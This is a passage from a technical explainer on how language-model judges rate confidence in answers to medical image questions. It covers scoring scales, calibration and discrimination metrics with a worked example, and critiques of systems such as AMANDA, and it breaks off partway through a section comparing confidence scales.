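# Using a language model to rate confidence in answers to medical image questions: scoring scales and reliability

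## What does it mean to rate confidence in an answer about a medical image, and how is a rating checked?

Medical visual question answering is the task of answering a written question about a medical image, such as an X-ray or a CT scan. Most current systems for it are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. They are wrong fairly often. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models of modest size on three standard test sets, and the models got between 43% and 65% of the answers right. A wrong answer tends to read as smoothly as a right one, which is why there is interest in confidence ratings. A confidence rating is a number attached to one answer that indicates how far a clinician or another program should trust it. One way to get a rating is to ask a language model for it.

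Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025) give an example from AMANDA, a system in which several models with different roles work on the same question. A vision-language model was given a chest X-ray and asked, "Has the midline of the mediastinum shifted?" (The mediastinum is the space between the lungs that holds the heart and windpipe; a collapsed lung, for instance, can pull it to one side.) The model answered that it had shifted to the right. A language model instructed to score the answer from 1 to 5 gave it a 1. The system then asked the vision-language model three follow-up questions, and it now replied that the heart and windpipe looked centered and that nothing in the lungs would explain a shift. A revised answer, "No", got a 4 and matched the reference answer.

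The scores matched the correctness of the answers here, but this is a single case that the developers chose to print. Testing whether the scores are reliable in general requires many answers already known to be right or wrong, and a decision about what the score measures.

The mediastinum question is closed because its answer comes from a fixed set of options, here yes and no. An open question is answered in free text, for example "What is the function of the rightmost organ in this picture?" *SLAKE* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2021) makes this distinction, and its dataset of the same name has 642 images with 14,028 question-answer pairs in English and Chinese. The other very widely used dataset, VQA-RAD, has 3,515 questions from clinical trainees about 315 images and was introduced in *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images* (Lau, Gayen and colleagues,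 2018). *Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning for Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) reports data leakage in VQA-RAD's official division into training and test questions and uses a different division. Datasets classify questions such as "Which organ is abnormal, heart or lung?" differently, so Byun and colleagues count only yes/no questions as closed. The definition affects comparisons between results because models do much better on yes/no questions than on the rest.

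### What the number can mean

If an answer scores 4 out of 5, the 4 could represent a probability, meaning that, say, three in four answers with this score are right. It could also be a grade for quality, meaning that the answer is mostly right but vague or incomplete. Or it could show how closely the answer matches a reference answer that an expert wrote in advance.

A grade for agreement with a reference answer is different from a probability that the answer is correct. Lau and colleagues give the example of a model that replies "right lung" when asked which lobe a lesion is in, when the reference answer is "right upper lobe". They award half a point. A judge (a language model prompted to score answers) could be certain that this reply is half right, so a middling grade doesn't necessarily indicate uncertainty. A probability must refer to a definite event, in this case "the answer is correct",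 and researchers can check it by counting how often that event occurs. Agreement with a reference answer can't be used to rate an answer about a new patient's scan, because no reference answer exists yet. Researchers use it afterwards, on test questions, to establish which answers were correct.

Prompts in use mix these meanings. In Wang and colleagues' instructions to the judge, a score of 1 means "completely uncertain" and 5 means "very certain". A few lines later, 5 describes an answer that is accurate and consistent with all the information provided, and 1 describes an answer that is largely incorrect or contradicted. If the question is whether the mediastinum has shifted, a judge that can't determine this should give a 1 by the first definition, and a judge that rates the answer as clearly wrong should give a 1 by the second. The score doesn't distinguish the two judges, even though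 for a yes/no question the first judge's probability that the answer is correct is about 0.5 and the second's is near 0.

Answers can be wrongly graded as correct or incorrect. For open questions, Byun and colleagues show a small language model the question, the reference answer and the answer being graded, and ask whether the two answers mean the same thing. A human expert labeled 125 of these comparisons, a harder sample than average because it included all 55 cases, out of 500, in which three language models had disagreed. The expert accepted 58 of the 64 answers that the small model accepted, and also accepted 19 that it rejected. Some of the apparent overconfidence on open questions is therefore probably due to strict grading, such as when a rater gives high confidence to "no disease" and the grader marks it wrong because the reference answer is "none".

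Wang and colleagues score an answer to an open question by the share of the reference answer's words it contains, and for yes/no questions they count only the first yes or no in the output. Most standard statistics for confidence require each answer to be marked right or wrong, so anyone starting from half points or word overlap first has to choose a cutoff for counting an answer as right.

### Who gives the rating, and from what information

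In a self-rating, the model that answered also gives the score. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had models choose one of five diagnoses and give a confidence from 0% to 100% in the same output. Byun and colleagues also tried a two-step version, in which the model answers first, then receives the question and its own answer in a new query and is asked for the probability that the answer is correct. This is still a self-rating, although the answer is labeled "proposed" in the second query.

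A separate judge is a different model from the one that answered. The scorer in AMANDA is a separate judge of the first answer about the mediastinum, which came from a vision-language model. It is less clearly a separate judge of the revised answer, because a language model in another role wrote that answer. If the same underlying model fills both roles, the second score is closer to a self-rating. The evidence for the revised answer also came from the vision-language model that had made the original mistake, so the scorer had no independent information about the X-ray.

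What the rater has in front of it varies as much as who the rater is:

| Set-up | Rater | Image | Caption | Earlier dialogue | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 5, Wang and colleagues | Language model | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Percentage given with the answer, Han and colleagues | Answering model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Percentage in a second query, Byun and colleagues | Answering model | Yes | No | Only its own answer | No |
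| Check of correctness, Byun and colleagues | Language model | No | No | No | Yes |

The last row describes a different task from the other three, although all four prompt a language model to assess an answer and papers use the word "judge" for both tasks. A judge with the reference answer compares the given answer against it, whereas a judge without one must estimate how likely the given answer is to be right. The second task is harder, and it is the one that arises in a clinic.

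A rater that cannot see the image can only compare text with text. In AMANDA, the text includes an automatically generated caption of the image, and the prompt warns that the caption may contain false information. The caption in the mediastinum case described hazy areas in both lungs but included nothing about the midline.

### Stated confidence, token probability and agreement among repeated answers

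Asking for a score is one of several ways to get a confidence out of a model. The name for it is verbalized confidence: the model states a number, or a phrase such as "highly likely", as part of its output. It works with any model that can follow an instruction, and it's cheap. The trouble is that nothing ties the stated number to a probability. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Confidence*, point out that "90% confident" is simply more generated text, which depends on the wording of the prompt, the output format and whatever the training rewarded. In medical visual question answering the stated numbers tend to be too high whether or not the answer is right, according to Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*

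Token probability comes from inside the model. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a raw score $z_t$ for every token $t$ in its vocabulary. For a yes/no question one can add up the scores for all the spellings of "yes" (yes, Yes, YES) and compare them with those for "no":

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{yes}} e^{z_t}}{\sum_{t \in \text{yes}} e^{z_t} + \sum_{t \in \text{no}} e^{z_t}}$$

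This takes no extra generation. But it works poorly for open questions, because the probability of a correct answer is spread over many wordings. Byun and colleagues give the examples "left ventricle", "the left ventricular region" and plain "left". The probability is also hard to interpret when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Methods that need access to a model's internals can't be used with closed commercial models, and *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) gives this as the reason research has shifted towards verbalized confidence.

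The remaining common approach is to ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and see how often the answers agree. If $\hat{a}$ is the most frequent of $N$ answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$, the confidence is its share:

$$c = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If 15 out of 20 answers are "no", the confidence in "no" is 0.75. Open questions first require grouping answers that mean the same thing, which Byun and colleagues do with another language model. They find that 10 to 20 repetitions are enough for stable estimates.

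The share of the top answer ignores what happened to the rest of the votes. Han and colleagues, who asked each question 20 times, therefore also computed a score from the entropy of the answers (a measure of how spread out they are):

$$R_H = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 k}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $k = 5$ is the number of options and $p_i$ is the share of answers that chose option $i$. Five identical answers give 1 and five different ones give 0. The patterns AAABB and AAABC both have a top share of 60%, but $R_H$ is about 0.58 for the first and 0.41 for the second, where the dissenting votes are more scattered. *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* applies the same idea to 15 repeated answers per question.

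Han and colleagues combine the signals by multiplying each option's share of the votes by the average confidence the model stated when choosing it. The option with the highest result becomes the answer. If option A gets 12 of 20 votes at a mean stated confidence of 80%, and B gets 8 votes at 90%, A scores 48 and B scores 36, so the answer is A. Xie and colleagues instead train small networks to estimate correctness from the model's internal activations.

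The number of output tokens needed to measure agreement among repeated answers depends on the length of the answers. In Byun and colleagues' measurements, ten bare answers to a yes/no question took 29 tokens in total, while one answer with a stated confidence took about 26. With step-by-step reasoning, the ten answers took 1,462.

The more serious limitation is that agreement measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. Byun and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-32B, one of their larger models, on the 355 yes/no questions in SLAKE's English test set. Its repeated answers agreed so often that its mean confidence was 1.000, but its accuracy was 0.80, which means it kept giving the same wrong answer to about one question in five.

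### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence rating should have two main properties, calibration and discrimination, which need separate statistics. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Below, $N$ is the number of answers, $p_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$ as a number between 0 and 1, and $y_i$ is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

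Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain calibration with 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8: about 80 of them should be correct. Perfect calibration means that this holds at every level of confidence $c$:

$$P(y = 1 \mid p = c) = c$$

No finite test can check this exactly, since there may be only one answer with a confidence of, say, 0.837. The usual solution is to sort the answers into $M$ groups by confidence and compare, within each group $m$, the accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_m$ with the mean confidence $\mathrm{conf}_m$. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers $n_m$ in the group:

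$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N} \left| \mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m \right|$$

A calibration error of zero is best. Guo and colleagues group answers into confidence ranges of equal width (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), while on a five-point scale each point is already a group. Equal widths work poorly for models that are almost always very confident, because nearly all the answers land in the top group or two, leaving too few in the others to measure accuracy reliably. For this reason, Byun and colleagues mainly report adaptive calibration error, a variant in which every group has the same number of answers. If a single badly miscalibrated group would be dangerous, one can report the largest gap between confidence and accuracy instead of the average.

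The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

It needs no groups. Lower is better. A wrong answer with a confidence of 1 adds a full 1 to the sum, while an answer at 0.5 adds 0.25 whether it's right or wrong. The Brier score responds to calibration and to discrimination together, which makes it a decent overall measure and a poor diagnostic one. (For a question with several options there is also a version that uses the probabilities of all the options. Han and colleagues use the simple one, with only right and wrong.)

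For discrimination the standard measure is AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve itself is unnecessary for understanding the number. Take every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. Let $W$ be the number of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score, $T$ the number of ties, and $N_1$ and $N_0$ the numbers of correct and incorrect answers. Then

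$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{W + \tfrac{1}{2} T}{N_1 N_0}$$

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. If every answer has the same score, all pairs are ties and AUROC is exactly 0.5. This happened with Qwen3-VL-32B on the yes/no questions in SLAKE, where every answer had a confidence of 1.00.

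Tied ratings matter more on a five-point scale than on a percentage scale, at least if the model uses the whole range of percentages. Studies that compare scales also use meta-d′, a measure of discrimination from signal detection theory, and the intraclass correlation, which measures how closely repeated ratings agree.

All of these are estimates from a limited number of questions. With 94 cases, Han and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.767 for GPT-5's combined score (95% confidence interval 0.668 to 0.866). At that sample size, a difference of a few hundredths between two methods is weak evidence that one is better.

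### A worked example with 100 answers

In an invented example, a judge scores 100 answers from 1 to 5, and 60 of the answers are correct. The confidence for a score $s$ is $(s-1)/4$, so a score of 1 becomes 0 and a score of 5 becomes 1.

| Score | Answers | Correct | Incorrect | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 32 | 8 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.080 |
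| 4 | 30 | 18 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | | 0.150 |

Mean confidence is $(40 \times 1 + 30 \times 0.75 + 10 \times 0.5 + 10 \times 0.25 + 10 \times 0)/100 = 0.70$. Accuracy is 0.60, so the judge is overconfident by 0.10 on average.

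The last column adds up to the ECE, which is 0.15. It's larger than 0.10 because the judge is too confident about answers with scores of 4 and 5 and not confident enough about those with 1 and 2. These errors partly cancel in the overall mean but not in the ECE. The perfect result for a score of 3 deserves little weight because it rests on ten answers, and one more correct answer would have opened a gap of 0.10.

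For the Brier score, add up the squared differences score by score:

- Score 5: the 32 correct answers add nothing and the 8 incorrect ones add 1 each, for a total of 8.
- Score 4: $18 \times 0.25^2 + 12 \times 0.75^2 = 7.875$.
- Score 3: $10 \times 0.5^2 = 2.5$.
- Score 2: $3 \times 0.75^2 + 7 \times 0.25^2 = 2.125$.
- Score 1: the 2 correct answers add 1 each, for a total of 2.

The sum is 22.5, so the judge's Brier score is 22.5/100 = 0.225. A rater that knew the overall accuracy but never looked at the individual answers could give every answer a confidence of 0.60, for a Brier score of $0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$. By this measure, the judge is only slightly better than that rater.

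AUROC compares each correct answer with each incorrect one, which gives $60 \times 40 = 2{,}400$ pairs. The 32 correct answers rated 5 each outscore 32 incorrect answers (1,024 pairs), the 18 rated 4 outscore 20 each (360), the 5 rated 3 outscore 15 each (75), and the 3 rated 2 outscore 8 each (24). The 2 rated 1 outscore none. The correct answer therefore has the higher rating in 1,483 pairs. Another $32 \times 8 + 18 \times 12 + 5 \times 5 + 3 \times 7 + 2 \times 8 = 534$ pairs are tied, and each tie counts as half. AUROC is therefore $(1{,}483 + 267)/2{,}400 = 0.729$.

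More than a fifth of the pairs are ties, mostly at scores of 4 and 5, which this judge gave to 70 of the 100 answers.

### Good ranking with bad calibration, and the reverse

The rater that gives 0.60 to all 100 answers is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its AUROC of 0.5 means its ratings are useless for picking out the wrong answers. A second rater gives 0.95 to every correct answer and 0.85 to every incorrect one. It ranks the answers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but it is very poorly calibrated, with an ECE of $0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.85 = 0.37$. Its ratings would work very well for a radiologist who wanted to double-check the most doubtful answers first, but a system that accepts every answer rated above a preset threshold of 0.8 would accept all 40 errors.

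*Regularising Deep Networks with Deep Generative Models* (2019) points out that, for image classifiers, random guessing can give an ECE near zero on a balanced test set. If half the answers in a set of yes/no questions are yes, random guesses with a confidence of 0.5 are right half the time, which matches the stated confidence.

On real medical questions, adjusting confidence scores can improve calibration without improving discrimination. Byun and colleagues took the verbalized confidence of three mid-sized models on yes/no questions and adjusted it with Platt scaling, which uses answers of known correctness to fit a smooth increasing curve from raw scores to probabilities. Average ECE fell from 0.243 to 0.038, but AUROC stayed between 0.52 and 0.60, depending on the model, because an increasing curve doesn't change the order of the answers. The calibration also looks less impressive when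 the answers are grouped differently, since the adaptive version of the calibration error was 0.109 after the same adjustment. Senoglu and colleagues, who retrain the model itself, report the two properties separately. Calibration error fell by at least 60%, and discrimination improved by at least 26%.

### The step from scale points to probabilities

The formula $(s-1)/4$ in the worked example was a choice. Nothing in a five-point scale makes a 5 mean certainty or a 4 mean 0.75, and other formulas are about as defensible. One could divide the score by 5. One could also cut the range from 0 to 1 into five equal parts and use the midpoints, which gives 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Here is what happens to the same 100 invented answers:

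| Confidence for scores 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.729 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.228 | 0.729 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.206 | 0.729 |
| Observed accuracies: 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.198 | 0.729 |

Using midpoints cuts the ECE nearly in half without any change to the judge. The last row uses the accuracies from the example itself, so its ECE is zero by construction. A fair test of that mapping would need new answers. AUROC is the same in every row because it depends only on the order of the scores.

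Verbal scales have the same problem. When Byun and colleagues let models choose from a list of phrases, they converted the phrases to numbers using a fixed table in which "almost certain" is 0.95, "likely" is 0.70, "about even" is 0.50 and "unlikely" is 0.30. If a model uses "likely" for answers that are right 60% of the time, the difference of 0.10 counts as miscalibration, although the error could equally lie in the table.

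For prompts like Wang and colleagues', the choice matters most at the bottom of the scale. A sensible value for a score of 1 is 0 if the score means that the answer is wrong, but 0.5 if it means complete uncertainty on a yes/no question. Mapping complete uncertainty to 0 would make a judge that follows its instructions look badly underconfident on such a question.

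## How does a language model judge score an answer from 1 to 5?

AMANDA, the system in the mediastinum example, is a good case study because Wang and colleagues published most of its prompts, including the judge's. The judge's score from 1 to 5 determines whether the system accepts an answer or keeps working on the question.

### The loop around the score

AMANDA needs no training of its own. A medical vision-language model, such as LLaVA-Med v1.5, receives the image, and by default GPT-4o fills all the other roles. A question goes through these steps:

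1. The vision-language model writes a caption and gives a first answer. The system requests the caption with one of 16 general instructions, picked at random, such as "Describe the following image in detail". The caption therefore isn't tailored to the question.
2. A reasoner (GPT-4o) reads the question, the caption and the first answer, and writes a refined answer. For closed questions, its instructions favor keeping the first answer unless something strongly contradicts it. The instructions for open questions have no such rule.
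3. The judge (also GPT-4o) scores the refined answer. If the score is high enough, the system stops here.
4. If the score is too low, GPT-4o writes up to three sub-questions, moving from the general appearance of the image to specific anatomy and then to detailed findings. The vision-language model answers them.
5. GPT-4o also picks out medical terms from the material so far and looks them up in SPOKE, a database of 42 million linked biomedical entries. The system keeps the most relevant facts and turns them into sentences.
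6. The reasoner answers again using the new material, and the judge scores the new answer.

Steps 4 to 6 make up one round, and the system runs at most three rounds. If the score is still too low after the third, the system returns the latest answer.

Most of the benefit of a round seems to come from the sub-questions. With LLaVA-Med v1.5, removing them lowered scores on the open and closed questions of VQA-RAD and SLAKE by 3.4 to 5.8 percentage points, while removing the database lookup lowered them by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

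### What the judge reads and what it must decide

The judge's instructions list five inputs: the question, the caption, the current answer, the history of the exchange, and similar questions with their answers. The similar questions are optional, and the template for the individual case has no slot for them. The history includes retrieved facts. The judge doesn't receive the image, so it can easily miss an error that appears in both the caption and the answer.

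The judge's prompt has only one criterion, which is contradictory evidence. The judge should look for information that strongly conflicts with the answer and lower its confidence if the conflict is significant. The prompt doesn't define "significant" or specify how much to lower the confidence. It also has no criterion for how hard the question is or how often the vision-language model gets such questions wrong, and both would matter for estimating the probability that the answer is correct.

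In paraphrase, the scores mean the following:

| Score | Quality of the answer | Conflict with the information provided |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Accurate | Nothing significant |
| 4 | Mostly correct, with small flaws or slight doubt | Not mentioned |
| 3 | Acceptable on the whole, with some doubt | Minor inconsistencies at most |
| 2 | Notably inaccurate or inconsistent | Some |
| 1 | Largely incorrect or inconsistent | Major contradictions |

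The judge has to give a score, then a brief explanation. A language model writes from left to right, so the explanation can't influence the score unless the model reasons before its visible reply. The explanation is better read as a justification of a score already given.

It is also unclear whether the system uses the explanation. Wang and colleagues write that every role adds its output to a shared history. In their pseudo-code, though, the judge returns only a number, and the history contains the caption, the first answer, the sub-questions with their answers, and the retrieved facts. If the pseudo-code is accurate, GPT-4o writes the sub-questions without access to the judge's explanation for the low score.

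### From 1 to 4 in the mediastinum case

Wang and colleagues printed the scores for the mediastinum case without the judge's explanations, so there is no way to tell why the first score was a 1. Nothing in the caption contradicted the answer that the midline had shifted, so there was no reason to mark it down under the single criterion. But nothing supported the answer either, so a 1 does fit the prompt's other definition, complete uncertainty. GPT-4o may also have judged that the haze the caption described in both lungs wouldn't push the mediastinum in one direction.

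The first of the three follow-up sub-questions was about visible signs of a shift, such as a displaced windpipe or heart. It nearly restates the original question, but the same vision-language model gave the opposite answer.

The database lookup added only the fact that lung disease can occur in the chest, the diaphragm and the mediastinum, among other places, which is irrelevant to whether the midline had moved.

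The judge could apply the criterion to the revised answer because all three new replies fit "No" and conflict with "Yes". It may have given a 4 rather than a 5 because the history still contained the original answer, which was a conflicting statement. The score rose from 1 to 4 mostly because the vision-language model changed what it wrote about the image.

### What happens after a score of 3

Wang and colleagues set the threshold at 3 out of 5 but describe the stopping rule inconsistently. In the text, the system stops when the score exceeds 3, but in the pseudo-code, it continues only while the score is below 3. An answer that scores 3 therefore gets another round under the rule in the text but not under the pseudo-code.

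The score definitions don't settle the matter, because a 3 means the answer is acceptable but somewhat doubtful. The pseudo-code is also simplified, as it omits the limit of three rounds. The difference could be large if the judge often gives a 3, but the paper doesn't report how often it gave each score. Anyone reproducing the results would need to check the released code.

### What the experiments measured

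Wang and colleagues compared stopping by score with always running three rounds. Stopping by score raised accuracy from 66.54% to 68.75% and cut the average number of rounds from 3.0 to 0.61. They don't name the benchmark in the text, but it was probably the closed questions of VQA-RAD with a model called Med-InstructBLIP, for which their main results also give 68.75%. The test set has 272 such questions, so the two percentages correspond to 181 and 187 correct answers. (Another model, Med-BLIVA, also got 68.75% on SLAKE's 416 closed questions, but no whole number of correct answers out of 416 gives 66.54%.) If this is right, the improvement is six more correct answers.

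Wang and colleagues put the efficiency gain from stopping by score at about 4.9 times, because it takes an average of 0.61 rounds instead of 3.0. This ratio leaves out the judge's work and the caption, first answer and first refinement that every question needs. By a rough count, three fixed rounds take 21 model calls per question and stopping by score takes about 8 on average, so it reduces calls by a factor of about 2.5.

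The same figures imply that the judge accepted more than a third of the final answers that were wrong. Questions averaged 0.61 extra rounds, so at most 61% had any extra round, and the judge accepted at least 39% of answers at first sight. At most 20% of questions used all three extra rounds, since 0.61/3 is about 0.20, and only those could end without the judge accepting an answer. Since 31% of final answers were wrong, the judge must have accepted a wrong answer on at least 11% of all questions.

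Another experiment removed the judge and ran a fixed number of rounds, this time with LLaVA-Med v1.5 as the vision-language model. The table shows the results in percent. Its last row shows how much the full system's results varied across five runs with different random seeds.

| | VQA-RAD, open | VQA-RAD, closed | SLAKE, open | SLAKE, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the judge | 42.19 | 61.03 | 54.39 | 70.43 |
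| Without the judge | 43.56 | 57.35 | 54.72 | 69.23 |
| Change after removal | +1.37 | −3.68 | +0.33 | −1.20 |
| Standard deviation across runs | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

Removing the judge hurt results on closed questions and, if anything, helped on open ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that closed questions suffer more from the noise that extra rounds add. Only the 3.68-point drop is clearly larger than chance variation, assuming the system varies about as much without the judge as with it. A difference between two single runs varies about 1.4 times as much as one run, or about 1.2 points for VQA-RAD's closed questions. Even the 3.68-point drop is less certain than it seems, because a note to the table of repeated runs calls the figures standard errors, not standard deviations. If they are standard errors of a five-run average, individual runs vary by more than twice the listed figures.

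These experiments also don't separate the value of the information in the scores from the effect of running fewer rounds. When the number of rounds was set in advance, accuracy rose and then fell as rounds were added, so a judge could help just by making the system stop sooner. Wang and colleagues don't report a control that stops at random with the same average of 0.61 rounds. If such a control did as well, the scores would be helping only by reducing the number of rounds.

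The paper also reports no figure for the calibration or discrimination of the scores. The five repeated runs measure the accuracy of the final answers, which could stay about the same even if the scores varied a good deal from run to run. The paper is decent evidence that the whole system improves on a vision-language model alone, but it gives almost no evidence on whether an answer scored 4 is more likely to be right than one scored 3.

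### An earlier system without a score

Before AMANDA, *IdealGPT* (You, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to decide when to stop questioning a vision-language model about everyday scenes. ChatGPT wrote sub-questions, the vision-language model answered them, and ChatGPT then used the replies and a caption to try to choose the right option. It gave no numerical score. Its prompt required an analysis, followed by either the number of an option or a statement that it wasn't sure. If it said it wasn't sure, another round began, and the analysis was passed to the model writing the next sub-questions. In the last permitted round, the prompt required a guess.

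On 500 questions about everyday scenes, IdealGPT's accuracy was 49.2% with one round, 53.2% with up to two and 55.8% with up to four. With the limit of four, it used an average of 1.8 rounds. That average isn't directly comparable with AMANDA's 0.61, because IdealGPT generates sub-questions about every image in its first round, while AMANDA does so only after a low score.

Wang and colleagues also ran IdealGPT on their medical benchmarks. Averaged over nine sets of results, LLaVA-Med v1.5 got 42.1% alone, 60.2% with IdealGPT and 61.5% with AMANDA. AMANDA's lead over IdealGPT was larger with the other two medical models, at 2.5 and 5.4 points. AMANDA's medical sub-questions and database lookup could explain its lead as easily as its five-point scale could, so the comparison doesn't show that a score works better than a plain "not sure".

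### Other scored checks in medical image systems

*A Multi-Agent System for Complex Reasoning in Radiology Visual Question Answering* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a design close to AMANDA's for multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, chooses an answer and explains it. A text-only medical model then estimates confidence in that answer. If the estimate is below 0.7, the same model reconsiders the question using five similar questions and their answers. The system revises an answer at most once and does not look at the image again.

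Adding this step raised accuracy from 54.29% to 63.66%, a much larger gain than AMANDA's judge produced. However, the 1,131 test questions were ones that at least three of five models had answered wrong, and MedGemma was one of the five. Revision is more likely to help when nearly half the answers are wrong than on easier questions, where it could change more correct answers to wrong ones. The experiment also didn't test revising every answer regardless of its score, so the gain may come more from the second attempt than from the confidence estimate. As with AMANDA, there is no calibration figure, and Yi and colleagues don't print the judge's prompt.

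A five-point score can also measure qualities other than correctness. In *Med-VRAgent* (2025), the judge is a vision-language model that sees a region of the image and awards points for relevance, covering the question and helpfulness. The fifth point is for a tailored, professional and insightful answer. None of the five points requires a correct answer, so a thorough, well-written mistake could score highly. The prompt asks for a short explanation before the score, which gives the model a chance to reason before scoring.

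*Med-VRAgent* uses the scores to steer a search through possible lines of reasoning. A score of 5 ends work on a region early, and if the chosen path scores below 4, the system looks up outside knowledge. The judge also writes comments for the model that guides the next attempt. In tests with a small vision-language model, adding these comments raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.4 points. This gain measures the effect of the comments alone, because the scores steered the search with or without them.

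Some judges rate the steps leading to an answer. In *EATS* (2026), a model scores each tool call on five criteria, from −1 to +1 in increments of 0.5. For relevance, +1 means that the tool's output directly addresses the condition in question, and −1 means that it concerns a different condition. The model is instructed not to judge the final answer. In *MIRA* (2026), a judge predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether a planned tool call will lead efficiently to the correct answer. The judge is given the correct answer, which is possible when producing training data but not with a new patient. Scores above 0.8 mark a critical step, scores from 0.5 to 0.7 a relevant one, and scores below 0.5 a wrong direction. The range from 0.7 to 0.8 has no description. Searches automatically get 0.8 without being judged.

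Other prompts ask whether the answer is correct and give no rubric. Xie and colleagues use one-line requests for a number from 0 to 100 as a baseline. One version attributes the answer to "someone", and another calls it a candidate answer. They also average the numbers from four wordings, which should reduce the influence of any one phrasing. The prompt in *Verification Mirage* (2026) asks for a verdict of correct or incorrect, a confidence from 0 to 1 and a brief explanation. The confidence presumably refers to the verdict, so "incorrect" with 0.9 would mean that the answer has about a 10% chance of being right. A program that read only the number would mistake this for high confidence in the answer. When the system uses the check in a loop, the answering model receives the verdict and explanation before it tries again.

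A judge that reads the proposed answer first may be inclined to agree with it. *FRAC-MAS* (2026), a system for diagnosing fractures, tries to avoid this by having a critic assess the X-ray before it sees the main models' diagnosis. The case goes to a human if the critic rejects that diagnosis, if the critic's own first choice is different and has a confidence above 0.6, or if a separate statistical check leaves more than one diagnosis plausible. The critic's confidence is in its own diagnosis, so high confidence can be a reason to distrust the main models' answer.

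*Harnessing Medical Visual-Language Models with Agentic Evidence Management* (2026) uses a critic to choose between two answers instead of giving a numerical score. One model answers twice, once from the image alone and once with a region marked by a segmentation tool, which outlines structures in the image. If the answers differ, the critic sees the image and both answers in random order and picks the one more likely to be correct. It is told to ignore length, fluency and expressed confidence. It is also told that both answers may be wrong, but it can't report this because it can only reply "A" or "B".

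## How many points should the scale have, and what should each point say?

AMANDA's judge gives scores from 1 to 5, while Han and colleagues asked their models for percentages. Two studies from 2026 tested whether the choice of scale matters, though neither used medical images. A scale from 0 to 5 gave the worst results in one study and the best in the other.

### Clustering on round numbers

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six language models answer text questions from three datasets and, in the same output, rate their confidence in each answer as a whole number. The datasets were MMLU (1,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), GSM8K (1,319 math word problems) and TruthfulQA (817 multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions). The prompt defined only the two ends of the scale, with the lowest number meaning "no confidence at all" and the highest "absolute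 certainty".

On the usual scale from 0 to 100, the models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and the three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of all ratings.

| Model | Most common rating | Its share | Share of top three | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 0.82 |
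| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 0.74 |

Every model's most common rating overstated its accuracy. Gemini was right 79% of the time when it gave a 100, and GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time when it gave a 95. The ratings still ranked answers reasonably well (see the AUROC column), so the less common ratings carry information.

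The entropy of the models' ratings on the 101-point scale was between 0.95 and 1.88 bits. A scale with $n$ equally used points has an entropy of $\log_2 n$, so the ratings were about as varied as ratings spread evenly over two to four points.

Dai and Wang suspect that round numbers dominate because they are common in training text. In two open models, multiples of five received over 92% of the probability among the most likely next tokens on the 0–100 scale, but less than 70% on a 0–20 scale. Multiples of five make up roughly the same fraction of both scales (21 of 101 values and 5 of 21), so their share of the available values doesn't explain the drop. On the shorter scale, 95% confidence corresponds to 19, which isn't a round number.

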